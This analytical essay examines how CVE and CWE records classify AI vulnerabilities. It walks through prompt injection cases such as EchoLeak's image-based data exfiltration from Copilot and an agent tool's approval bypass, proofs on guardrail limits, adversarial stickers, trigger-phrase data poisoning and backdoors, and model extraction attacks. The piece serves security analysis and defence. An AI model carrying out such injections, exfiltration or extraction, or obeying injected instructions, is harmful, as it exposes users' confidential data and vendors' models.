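The CVE records mostly describe mistakes in two different parts of the software around the model. Vikunja's software put text from other project members in the most trusted section of the prompt. Mistakes like this can be fixed with ordinary software repairs. GitLab fixed a similar one in October 2026, in the code that assembles the conversation for its AI agents. A record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an AI coding tool, identifies the faulty function, its file and the change that repaired it.

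Other records describe excessive or badly guarded permissions. Vibe-Trading sent the operating system any command the model wrote, without checking it against a list of permitted commands or asking a person to approve it. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a library of functions for AI agents, asked a person for approval before running Python code. But according to CIRCL's copy of the record, a crafted prompt could make the model call the Python function through a second tool, with a setting that skipped the approval step. Amazon assigned CWE-1427 to the flaw, though the prompt was only the attacker's way of reaching a faulty approval check. An engineer searching for similar flaws would learn more from a weakness type for missing authorisation.

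Neither flaw would have mattered if the model had ignored the malicious text. David C's account of how models work supports the view that the underlying cause is in the model, and better training can make attacks fail more often. But a weakness type should lead to a repair, and the repair that Amazon's customers could install was in the library. MITRE notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities ultimately come from weaknesses common in all kinds of software.

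CWE can record more than one mistake for a single vulnerability. MITRE's examples for CWE-1427 include chains, in which one weakness leads to another. In one example, prompt injection makes a service fetch data from an address the attacker chose (CWE-918). In another, it makes a database tool run the attacker's Python code (CWE-94). Some assessors already assign two types. For example, a malicious project could replace the AI's instructions in Eclipse Theia, a programming environment. The vulnerability's record on GCVE cites both CWE-1427 and CWE-829, which covers including functionality from an untrusted source.

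A chain best describes an attack that needs both a badly built prompt and an unguarded tool, but counts by weakness type will then include some flaws twice.

### EchoLeak, step by step

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to open it. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material and write an answer containing an image whose web address included some of that material. The employee's browser would then request the image, sending the data out.

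Microsoft had several defences, including a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on links and image addresses. Aim Security's attack got past all of them.

MITRE ATLAS's term for the technique is indirect prompt injection. The flaw clearly meets most of the criteria for a CVE identifier. It breached confidentiality, it depended on specific gaps in one product's defences, and the product belonged to Microsoft, which assigns its own CVE identifiers. It is less clear whether outsiders could act on the record, because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. Microsoft also said no customers had been affected. It still published CVE-2025-32711, in line with its 2024 decision to publish records for cloud flaws that need no customer action.

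Choosing the weakness is harder because several entries could apply. Microsoft's description refers to "AI command injection", which suggests CWE-77 or a similar entry. An assessor could instead choose CWE-1427, because Copilot's prompt mixed a stranger's email with its instructions, though the mapping note gives a reason to hesitate before using it for indirect attacks. Another option is CWE-1426, MITRE's entry for unchecked output, because the data left through Copilot's answer. An older entry, CWE-441, covers a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges.

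All four are defensible. CWE-1426 would be best if Microsoft fixed the flaw by blocking the image, and CWE-1427 if it changed how retrieved email enters the prompt. Only Microsoft can confirm which it did, because outsiders can't examine changes on its servers. Without that confirmation, the best choice would be a chain from CWE-1427 to CWE-1426, which covers both the email's entry into the prompt and the image in the output.

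Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, or "critical". CVSS version 3.1 gives that score to an attack that needs no prior access and no action by the victim, crosses into a separately secured part of the system, exposes all the data and alters a little of it. An assessor who thought the attack only exposed data and stayed within one security boundary would score it 7.5. Counting the employee's question to Copilot as user interaction would lower the score further, to 6.5. Amazon answered the CVSS questions this last way for another flaw in Strands Agents Tools, which revealed passwords and other secrets, and scored it 6.5. Reasonable people could interpret the questions differently and score EchoLeak at either 6.5 or 9.3.

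The GitLab flaw CVE-2024-3303 also exposed private text, but customers who ran their own copies of GitLab could check their version against the record. The record cited CWE-1427 less than three months after that entry appeared. GCVE's copy of the record links to the issue and the researcher's report, but both require permission to read, so an outsider can't verify that classification either.

The GitLab flaw has a score of 6.4, or "medium", in a third-party list of CVE records. According to CIRCL, however, CISA rated its technical impact "total", which is meant for flaws that give an attacker full control of the software or access to everything on the system. This flaw exposed private issues, so the rating probably overstates what an attacker could gain, unless CISA had information that isn't in the public summary.

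### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Security engineers often explain prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection, a comparison David C thinks is dangerous. In both, an attacker supplies data that the system treats as an instruction. But SQL injection has a complete fix, the parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the database the structure of the command separately from the values a visitor typed. The database never interprets those values as part of the command.

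No language model has an equivalent. Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions, mark which text is data or try to detect attacks. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but each tries to add a distinction between instructions and data that the model's design lacks. He is particularly wary of filters that block known malicious phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. This conflicts with CWE-1427, which rates input cleaning highly, but David C's argument is stronger for free text.

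He proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". An ordinary confused deputy can be repaired, but with a language model, the designer should assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed and limit what a successful attack can do. One simple rule, from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools that the stranger could use. Under that rule, EchoLeak's attacker could still have influenced Copilot's answer but could not have used Copilot to reach the employee's confidential files.

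The rule makes these assistants less useful, because people buy them to combine outside messages with private information. An assistant that can't look at the calendar while reading a client's email is not much help in arranging a meeting. David C accepts this limitation and writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

The comparison with SQL injection is still useful for naming the mistake and for products whose input has a fixed format, like the program that accepts only CWE numbers. David C says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted databases without protection, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if companies add AI to their products as carelessly. He bases his claim that no complete fix exists on how current models work. He writes that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated,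 so a different design might still allow a complete fix.

### Can anyone prove that guardrails must fail?

Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist and the lead author of its attack taxonomy, tries to prove in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that for any set of guardrails, some prompt will evade them. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026, and NIST presented it the next month as proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust. Vassilev writes mainly about jailbreaks but also discusses attacks through retrieved documents.

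Vassilev assumes a company has a policy dividing prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones. He models the guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement. In the first version of the argument, prompts can be any length and computing power is unlimited. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding harmless text.

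The proof adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any number n, the statement "no program of n bits or fewer outputs this prompt" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs are that short and each outputs at most one prompt.

Suppose the checker could verify a proof of the statement for one of them. Then a program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt with a valid proof. This program would be short, because the only part that grows with n is the number n itself. If n is one million, writing it down takes 20 bits, so if the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is 10,020. The program would then output a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction. So for a large enough n, the checker can't verify the statement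 for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

The mathematics up to this point is standard, but Vassilev's conclusion about jailbreaks doesn't follow from it. The checker can't verify a statement about the length of the shortest program that outputs the prompt, but a guardrail doesn't need to know this length to block the prompt. A guardrail that refused everything would block every forbidden prompt, though it would be useless. The search program, as Vassilev writes it, also has to go through the forbidden prompts, so the proof assumes that a program can identify them. Such a program would already be a perfect guardrail for the policy.

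A second version covers real models, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, so a company could in principle list every forbidden one. Vassilev rightly says that there are far too many to test. This is a strong practical objection to claims of complete protection, but it doesn't depend on Gödel.

The preprint *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a more careful account of the limits of guards that inspect a model's output. If the model can produce any text, a guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if the policy is "decidable", meaning that some program can always determine in finite time whether an output is forbidden. A ban on a fixed list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on code that would do something harmful when run is not, in general. If a policy is undecidable,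 every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, and a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Amer and colleagues say this doesn't mean that mistakes are common in practice. They also identify cases where perfect enforcement is possible, including when a monitor sees every action an agent attempts and can stop it. For example, a company could block email to outside addresses by checking each recipient, without judging whether the model's text was malicious. This gives mathematical support to David C's advice to limit actions.

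*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a third result, which applies directly to prompt injection filters that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. It proves that such a filter can't treat similar prompts similarly, leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every unsafe prompt safe all at once. If someone gradually changes a safe prompt until it becomes dangerous, the filter must leave each version unchanged up to the danger threshold. If it then suddenly rewrote the prompt at the threshold into something quite different, it would be treating two nearly identical prompts differently.

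On its own, the theorem proves only that some borderline prompt gets through unchanged. A clearly unsafe prompt stays unsafe after filtering if danger rises more steeply past the threshold than the filter can compensate for. Bhatt and colleagues report seeing this in two of the three models they tested. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a vendor that claims its rewriting filter stops all prompt injection, but it doesn't cover many real defences, including filters that refuse suspicious prompts, checks on output, better training and human review.

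None of these results proves that prompt injection is unfixable in every possible design. For products on sale now, the mechanism David C describes and the continuing success of attacks are better evidence than these results. Vassilev's practical advice is sound even if his proof falls short. He recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating guardrails and preparing to recover quickly, so that a successful attack would require more resources than attackers have.

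### What happens to a system built around patches

A CVE record usually lists the version to install, which can falsely reassure administrators when the flaw is prompt injection. Amazon fixed the approval check in Strands Agents Tools in version 0.8.5. About two months later, it published the record for the flaw that revealed secrets, which it fixed in version 0.8.6. Both fixes were real and both records cite CWE-1427, but a customer would have been wrong to assume that the first update had fixed prompt injection.

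Some records, including those for LangAlpha and OpsTree REMS, list affected versions but no fixed version. An administrator can still remove the agent's access to sensitive tools, require approval for its actions or stop using it. A scanner that compares version numbers doesn't detect these changes, so it would report a well-restricted agent as just as vulnerable as an unrestricted one.

A fix may also stop working when the model changes. The CWE-1427 entry recommends repeating each test several times, because a model's answers vary, and testing again whenever the model or its weights change. If a company builds its assistant on another company's model, an update by the supplier could make an old attack work again even though the assistant's version number stays the same. CVE records have no good way to show this.

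The records would be more reliable if vendors described the restriction they added. Customers can't tell what changed from a note such as "Version 2.1 resolves a prompt injection issue." If the note were "From version 2.1, the agent can't run a command without a person's approval," anyone could test it, and it would remain true if the vendor replaced the model. Vendors could reserve "fixed" for restrictions like these and describe better training or filtering as a reduction in risk. Customers would then know when some risk remained and could decide whether to give the agent access to anything valuable.

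## Classifying adversarial inputs and poisoned training data

A company can limit the damage from a prompt injection by removing some of an assistant's permissions. This is harder with a car that reads road signs, because the car has to act on what its camera shows. If a few stickers make the car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, an assessor has to decide what the flaw is. There may be a flaw even if the model was trained as planned.

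### How attackers can fool a correctly trained model

A classifier takes an input *x*, such as the brightness values in a photograph, and returns a label, *f(x)*. An adversarial example is a second input, *x′*, that meets two conditions:

1. No value in *x′* differs from the matching value in *x* by more than a set limit, ε (epsilon).
2. *f(x′)* is a different label from *f(x)*.

Researchers also use other measures, such as the total change across all the values. They normally set the limit low enough that the correct label stays the same, so a person would still see a stop sign.

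Here is an invented classifier. A camera takes 400 brightness readings of a sign, measured from a neutral grey. The readings average 0.1 on a stop sign and −0.1 on a speed-limit sign. Each reading also varies at random, independently of the others, along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. One reading alone identifies the sign correctly only 58% of the time. If the two signs are equally common, the best possible classifier adds up all 400 readings and answers "stop" when the total is above zero. The average total for a stop sign is:

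400 × 0.1 = 40

The total has a standard deviation of √400 × 0.5 = 10. The classifier therefore makes a mistake only when the total is four standard deviations from its average, which happens about once in 30,000 signs.

Now suppose ε is 0.15 and an attacker darkens every reading on a stop sign by that amount:

400 × (0.1 − 0.15) = −20

The classifier now misreads about 98% of stop signs, even though each reading has changed by less than a third of its normal random variation. The attack works because all 400 changes push the total in the same direction. If the attacker had made each reading lighter or darker at random, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, and the total would typically have moved by about 3.

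Better training would not help, because an attacker could use changes of only 0.1 to darken stop signs and lighten speed-limit signs until both produced the same range of readings. No classifier could then tell them apart from those readings alone. The carmaker would need other information, such as a map or a second kind of sensor.

Real classifiers usually fall further short of the best possible classifier than this. A person can still read most doctored signs, so the image contains information that a better model could use. The example shows only that an attack can succeed even when nobody made a mistake in training.

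The limit on the size of the change is also a poor test of whether a report deserves attention. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers favour small changes because these are easier to analyse mathematically. An attacker who can alter an image file can usually alter as much of it as they like, and a sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount.

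### Where the flaw is

In the invented example, the classifier is as accurate as its readings allow. The carmaker was wrong to rely on those readings alone when strangers could alter the sign. The same classifier could sort holiday pictures in a photo album without creating a security problem.

Spring and colleagues use an analogy from their co-author Allen Householder. Image classifiers became vulnerable to stickers on stop signs only when companies put the classifiers in self-driving cars, just as buildings became vulnerable to aeroplanes only when someone invented aeroplanes. On this view, an assessor has to look at the product and its surroundings. The operator may also be able to intervene in several places, including the sensor, the software that checks the model's answer and the environment.

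A company can issue a CVE identifier for a flaw and fix the flaw by changing a model. Apple did this with CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in its face-recognition login, Face ID, which it fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple gave few details, so outsiders can't tell whether an altered input caused the problem.

### What CWE-1039 adds

MITRE's weakness type for adversarial inputs, *CWE-1039*, dates from March 2018, long before its entries on language models. It applies to a product that uses an automated mechanism, such as machine learning, to recognise complex inputs but "does not properly detect or handle" inputs that someone has altered or constructed to cause a wrong answer.

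This definition describes the result of an attack more than the mistake behind it. MITRE suggests that the cause may be too little training data or inadequate testing, but more data would not protect the hypothetical classifier, which is already the best possible. An engineer who learns that a product has CWE-1039 knows that someone fooled it, but not whether to retrain the model, add a sensor, or stop using its output to unlock a door.

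CWE-1039 is also very general. MITRE arranges weaknesses in levels, from broad "pillars" through "classes" to "bases", which are specific enough to suggest methods of detection and prevention. MITRE lists the other three AI-specific entries as bases, but CWE-1039 is a class with no bases beneath it, so assessors have no more precise entry to choose within the same branch. MITRE tells them to look carefully for the original mistake and accepts CWE-1039 if they find no better option.

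MITRE is not sure where CWE-1039 belongs either. It files the entry under both "Protection Mechanism Failure" and "Incorrect Comparison", and suggests the entry might fit better beside a weakness in converting data types. The entry also covers chatbots, and MITRE says jailbreaking them is "better known as prompt injection attacks". This treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as the same attack, although NIST defines them separately. It also makes the entry overlap with CWE-1427, the entry for prompts.

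Few assessors use CWE-1039. In mid-2026, cve.yack.one's *CWE-1039*, a third-party list, had three CVE records. One concerns Aidex, a product in which a logged-in user could list other people's credentials and change their accounts. Another record with this weakness type, in GCVE's *CWE-1039*, concerns Snort, software that inspects network traffic for attacks. A flaw in one module let specially made traffic get past Snort's inspection of file transfers. Cisco doesn't mention machine learning in its description. The label is defensible because Snort does recognise complex inputs automatically, but the record doesn't belong in a count of attacks on AI models.

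The clearest case is CVE-2025-26644, a flaw in Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for logging in with a face or fingerprint. Microsoft published the record in April 2025. It is useful to administrators because it applies to particular versions of Windows. For example, *CVE-2025-26644* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists Windows 10 version 22H2 as vulnerable before build 19045.5737 and gives the flaw a severity score of 5.1.

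The record is much less useful to engineers. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-26644*, the official copy, Microsoft's one-sentence description repeats the title of CWE-1039 almost word for word and adds that an unauthorised attacker could perform "spoofing locally". It doesn't specify whether the attacker used a printed photograph, a mask or an altered camera signal. The weakness type is correct but adds no information to the description.

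### The CERT/CC test case of 2020

In March 2020, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, VU#425163, that covered classifiers trained by gradient descent in general. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, and nearly all neural networks are trained this way. According to the note, an attacker who can influence the inputs to such a classifier can make it give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing.

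CERT/CC's examples included speech recognition that transcribes words the attacker chose, and glasses frames that make a face-recognition system identify the wearer as someone else. In a 2019 test on a closed road, stickers on the road surface made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes. Known attacks took between seconds and weeks to compute on ordinary hardware.

The note's practical warning is sound, but its formal definition goes too far if read literally. Under that definition, the attacker can find a successful change smaller than "some arbitrary" ε. But no change smaller than 0.1 per reading would make the invented classifier misread an average stop sign. Most inputs to real neural networks also have a margin within which the label stays the same, though it may be very small.

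The note differs from an ordinary advisory. CERT/CC notified no vendors, because the problem did not belong to any particular product, and left the severity fields blank. It knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training models on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder but still possible, and adding other protections around the model. It also warned that cleaning inputs before they reach the model does not work against an attacker who knows about the cleaning. MITRE still lists such cleaning among its suggested mitigations for CWE-1039.

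Three of the four people who wrote the note then worked with April Galyardt on the paper by Spring and colleagues, which is about what would happen if flaws like this one received CVE identifiers. They started with the rules then in force, under which assessors were supposed to treat a violation of a product's security policy as a vulnerability. A classifier has no written rule that an altered sign would break, but its acceptable error rate might serve as one. For the invented classifier, the attack raises the error rate on stop signs from about 1 in 30,000 to 98%.

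They then asked how many identifiers to assign. Under the rules, as in the 2024 version, products that share a method need separate identifiers only if the method has a secure use. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so they concluded that the rules called for a single identifier. MD5, a method for producing short fingerprints of files, was a precedent. It received a single identifier after researchers found that two different files could share a fingerprint.

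Several analysts at CERT/CC disagreed and thought the problem was a type of weakness. Nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody could issue a fix. Attackers can't reach every model trained with it. Many organisations also require staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier, but the staff would have had nothing to install. The paper recommends neither option.

The analysts had the better argument, partly because the rule that Spring and colleagues relied on concerns whether developers can *use* a method securely, not whether they can train a model that nobody can fool. A company can use a vulnerable classifier safely by keeping hostile inputs away from it or by not letting it make important decisions alone. As with assistants built on a language model, products that lack such protections should therefore receive separate identifiers.

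Spring and colleagues also considered giving identifiers to individual trained models. Their example was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides its wearer from two popular person detectors, and they nicknamed the hypothetical record "CVE-tee". A record about one model and one attack could include practical advice, such as requiring uniforms at a guarded site or switching to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool because the attacker would have to make clothing with a misleading heat pattern.

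The drawback was that every release would start with an open CVE record, because every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences. Spring and colleagues thought these records might usefully warn people but might also discourage researchers from sharing models. They expected no more than several hundred such records a year. Companies appear to have issued far fewer, since three records are filed under CWE-1039, although assessors could have filed some under other weakness types.

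CERT/CC's note, last revised in June 2020, has no CVE identifier. Companies have assigned identifiers to flaws in particular products, as Microsoft did for Windows Hello. MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses has grown slowly. Spring and colleagues compared it with a list of 11 deliberate attacks on machine learning and found an entry for only one, so they suggested adding at least ten more. By version 4.20, in April 2026, MITRE had added three AI-specific entries, but none covered poisoning or model theft, two of the attacks on the list.

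### What "adversarial attack" means

NIST (2025) uses "adversarial attacks" for attacks on machine learning during training or deployment, including poisoning the training data, fooling the finished model and extracting private information from it. It reserves "adversarial example" for altered inputs and calls attacks that use them "evasion".

NVIDIA uses "adversarial" more narrowly. It lists "adversarial queries" separately from extraction, inference and poisoning, so it does not class poisoning as an adversarial attack. It does count jailbreak prompts as adversarial inputs, whereas *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), a framework for testing the security of AI systems, uses "adversarial examples" for images with changes too small to see.

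Because of this difference, when a company's disclosure policy excludes "adversarial attacks", a researcher who has found poisoned training data can't tell whether the company wants the report. The company may have meant to exclude only images that fool classifiers, since people can keep producing them indefinitely. The difference also affects statistics, since a count of adversarial attacks could include stolen training data under NIST's usage but not under NVIDIA's. A policy or vulnerability record should name the particular attack, such as "altered input" or "poisoned training data", and leave "adversarial" for discussions of the whole field.

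### Poisoned data and tampered weights

Poisoning is easier to classify because someone has changed a particular thing. Suppose the invented classifier also takes a reading from the corner of the picture, which is almost always zero, and gives it no weight. An attacker who can edit the model sets that weight to −100. The classifier works as well as before until someone puts a bright sticker in the corner, which raises the reading to 1:

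40 − (100 × 1) = −60

If someone tampers with a model so that it reads the average stop sign as a speed limit, the model has a backdoor that ordinary accuracy tests would almost certainly miss. NIST notes that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, because otherwise the model's mistakes would make users suspicious. But the tampered file differs from the original by one number, so anyone with both files can see that they don't match, and a user can replace the tampered file with the original.

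If the attacker poisons the training data instead, there may be no clean original to compare. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported training language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with random text. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish when a prompt contained the phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents.

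Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the researchers did not know whether the same number of documents would work for larger models or more dangerous behaviour. Still, a developer would struggle to find 250 bad documents in a collection that size, and might learn of the backdoor only when someone reported the trigger.

Once someone has reported a backdoor in a model's weights, a CVE record could name the model, give a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file and point to a retrained version. Companies that had downloaded the model could check whether they had that file, which they can't do with a warning about classifiers in general. This is why NVIDIA makes an exception for backdoored weights.

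The main alternative is to treat the file as a malicious package, meaning software that someone published to harm those who install it. Open-source security teams already keep lists of malicious packages, and some lists assign their own identifiers, so a file without a CVE number can still have a shared name. The usual advice for a vulnerability is to upgrade, whereas users of a malicious package should remove it and find out what it has already done. A bank that had used a backdoored fraud detector for six months would need to replace the model and re-examine the payments it had approved.

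The choice should depend on who published the file. If a developer unknowingly trained its official model on poisoned data, its product has a vulnerability and needs a CVE record. The same is true if an intruder replaced the official download, though the break-in should also be investigated. If a stranger uploaded a tampered copy under a similar name, the developer's product is unaffected and the copy belongs on a list of malicious packages. The CVE rules probably allow an identifier for the copy too, but a record under the developer's name could lead users to remove the genuine model.

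Poisoned datasets are harder to classify. Many models may have been trained on the same public dataset, but each developer filters it differently, so only some will have learned the backdoor. A warning about the dataset should go out immediately, but each model needs to be tested with the trigger before anyone issues a CVE record for it.

The weakness type is classified separately. Tampered weights fit closely enough under CWE-506, the much older entry for embedded malicious code. If the developer accepted training data without checking its source, an entry for missing checks on data would give engineers a better idea of what to change.

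### How to handle each kind of report

An assessor needs different evidence for the two kinds of report. For an altered input, a single photograph that fools a classifier is weak evidence. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend that testers also report how often the attack succeeds and under what conditions. For example, a tester might report that a sticker fooled a named car's software on 18 of 20 approaches in daylight. For poisoning, the assessor needs the exact file or dataset, the trigger if anyone knows it, and a comparison with a clean version if one exists.

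With that evidence, the assessor could use these rules:

| What the report shows | How to classify it |
|---|---|
| An altered input fools a model, but no security decision or other protected function depends on the answer | An accuracy problem, with no CVE identifier |
| An altered input defeats a protection or corrupts an important decision in a named product | A vulnerability in that product, with CWE-1039 only if the assessor can't find a more specific mistake |
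| The same method fools most models of its kind | An attack technique, with CVE identifiers only for products that fail to guard against it |
| An input reliably fools one downloadable model, and retraining removes the problem | A vulnerability in that version of the model |
| A developer's official model contains a backdoor | A vulnerability in the affected versions, and a supply-chain incident if someone planted it |
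| A stranger has published a tampered copy of a model | A malicious package, identified by the file's fingerprint |
| A public dataset contains poisoned data, but nobody has shown that a model learned from it | A warning about the dataset, with no CVE identifier for any model yet |

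## Classifying model extraction

In model extraction, a developer can lose something valuable even when the model answers every question correctly, whereas altered inputs and poisoned data make a model give wrong answers. People use the term for three different events. In weight theft, an intruder copies the file that holds the model's parameters. In parameter recovery, someone works out some of the parameters from the model's answers. In distillation, another developer trains a second model on those answers to behave similarly, without learning the original's parameters.

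Weight theft is the easiest to classify because the existing system covers it. If a storage server lets strangers download model weights without a password, the vulnerability is the missing check, just as it would be if the files held payroll records. An employee who leaves with a copy of the weights may not have exploited any vulnerability.

### Recovering parameters from answers

Suppose a lender's model takes two numbers, an applicant's income and debt on some fixed scale, and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability *p*. Anyone can reverse the last step:

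ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁ × income + *w*₂ × debt + *b*

The attacker doesn't know *w*₁, *w*₂ or *b*, but three queries are enough to find them:

| Income, debt | Probability returned | ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.2689 | −1.0 | *b* = −1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.7311 | 1.0 | *w*₁ = 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1824 | −1.5 | *w*₂ = −1.5 − (−1) = −0.5 |

An attacker can recover the whole of a model with *d* inputs by solving for its *d* weights and one bias. Each query gives one equation, so *d* + 1 queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that random queries nearly always meet this condition. They tested their attacks on models they had trained themselves on commercial services. Copying one logistic regression on Amazon's service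 took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

The attack takes more queries when the service reveals less. If the lender answered just "yes" or "no", each answer would show only which side of a threshold the applicant fell on. Tramèr and colleagues could still copy several kinds of model almost perfectly from such answers, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. More complicated models also take more queries. Copying a small neural network with 20 hidden units took 54,100 on average, according to *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017).

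In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of several language models that OpenAI was selling (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). A language model reduces the text so far to a list of numbers, which its last layer turns into a score for every possible next token. If the list has 2,048 numbers, an attacker who has collected 2,048 independent sets of scores will find that every further set is a combination of the earlier ones. The number of independent sets collected before new ones stop adding information is therefore the length of the list. The same data gives the layer's weights, except for a transformation that the outputs can't reveal.

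OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers could therefore work through the whole vocabulary by pushing four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a reference token. They copied the last layer of two older models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also found the length of the list in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but OpenAI asked them not to publish that number.

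OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several ways to do this, such as refusing queries that both adjust scores and ask for probabilities. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer and no immediate practical use for the layer they had copied. Even so, the flaw was much like an ordinary vulnerability because it exposed information the companies kept secret, through particular options they could restrict.

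Attacks on logistic regression recover the exact weights, so NIST's statement that researchers have shown exact extraction to be impossible is too broad. It is true of models like OpenAI's, in which different sets of parameters can produce identical answers, so an attacker can't tell from the answers alone which set is the original.

### Five categories for the same attack

NIST classifies model extraction as a privacy attack. It explains in a footnote that "privacy" here refers to the loss of confidential information about the model, which need not include personal information. A company's privacy officer could easily misread the label and look for affected people when there are none.

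ATLAS treats extraction as a form of exfiltration, the removal of data from a victim's system. MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, covers both leaking training data and copying the model itself. The subtechnique for copying, reproduced in D3FEND's *Extract AI Model*, describes distillation, in which an adversary collects a model's answers and uses them to train a separate model that mimics it. NIST's definition is about architecture and parameters, so two analysts who write "model extraction" could mean different attacks.

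NVIDIA attributes model extraction to weak access control in the application that serves the model, an explanation that fits the attack by Carlini and colleagues well. Lawyers use two other categories, breach of the provider's terms of service and theft of trade secrets.

Each category gives the problem to different people:

| Category | Who acts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy attack | The model's developer, since NIST's taxonomy is voluntary | Reveal less with each answer |
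| Exfiltration | The provider's security team | Detect the pattern of queries and block the accounts |
| Missing access control | The maker of the serving application and, if the flaw qualifies, a CNA | Repair the application and publish a CVE record |
| Breach of terms of service | The provider, and a court if it sues | Close the accounts or claim damages |
| Theft of trade secrets | A court, or prosecutors in a criminal case | An injunction, damages or a criminal penalty |

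Only missing access control leads naturally to a CVE identifier. The trade-secret category fits weight theft best. US law generally allows people to learn a trade secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, so a provider would have a weaker case against someone who only queried the model. The case would be stronger if that person used fake accounts, because the same law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret.

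### Why vendors want reports that CWE can't label

None of the four AI-specific weaknesses in CWE 4.20 covers extraction. The gap is understandable, because a CWE entry has to identify a mistake, and extraction can follow from several, such as returning detailed probabilities or failing to limit queries. Some extraction involves no mistake that an engineer would recognise. An older entry, CWE-799, already covers products that don't properly limit how often someone can interact with them.

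Vendors nevertheless want to hear about model extraction, probably because they are its victims. Nearly all the disclosure policies in which Piao and colleagues found a mention of extraction accept reports of it. A company that has spent heavily on training a model loses money if a competitor can copy it cheaply, so a private warning is well worth paying a researcher for. A jailbreak usually costs the vendor much less, and people can keep finding new ones.

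The same incentive discourages vendors from publishing a CVE record. Competitors would learn from the record that the method worked, and customers would usually have nothing to install. Vendors can therefore welcome extraction reports for years without adding any to the CVE list. This probably also gives MITRE fewer documented cases to draw on when writing a CWE entry.

### The copied spam filter

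Proofpoint sells software that filters companies' email. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published code that collects the scores its filter gave to emails and trains a copy of the scoring model. The filter wrote these scores into each email's headers, the technical information that travels with the message. An outside sender would not normally see them, but if the sender wrote to an address that didn't exist, another mail server behind the filter could return the message with the scores attached.

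With enough scored messages, an attacker could learn which words improved a message's score and test new emails on the copy before sending them. Tramèr and colleagues had warned in 2016 that extraction could be a step towards evading a spam filter.

MITRE's official record, *CVE-2019-20634*, dates from 30 March 2020 and covers Proofpoint Email Protection up to 8 September 2019. MITRE assigned the identifier, although Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) attributes its publication to NIST. The title of Proofpoint's page also misprints the number as CVE-2019-20364.

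Proofpoint disputed the impact. It said it updated its spam rules every five minutes, that most customers also used a newer engine that the technique couldn't copy, and that the copied score did not directly decide which emails to block. If so, a copy would have gone out of date quickly and predicted the final decision poorly. But Proofpoint accepted that all versions of Email Protection were affected, and told customers they could protect themselves by rejecting mail to invalid addresses before it reached the next server, or by no longer adding the scores to headers.

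Those instructions are the main reason this case suits a CVE record, although most extraction doesn't. Customers could act on them and use the record to identify the affected product. The flaw was also specific, since outsiders got the scores by a route that customers could close. Keeping the model secret also helped protect customers, because an attacker who understood the filter could get more malicious email past it. When someone copies a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, the developer is usually the only victim and the only one who can respond.

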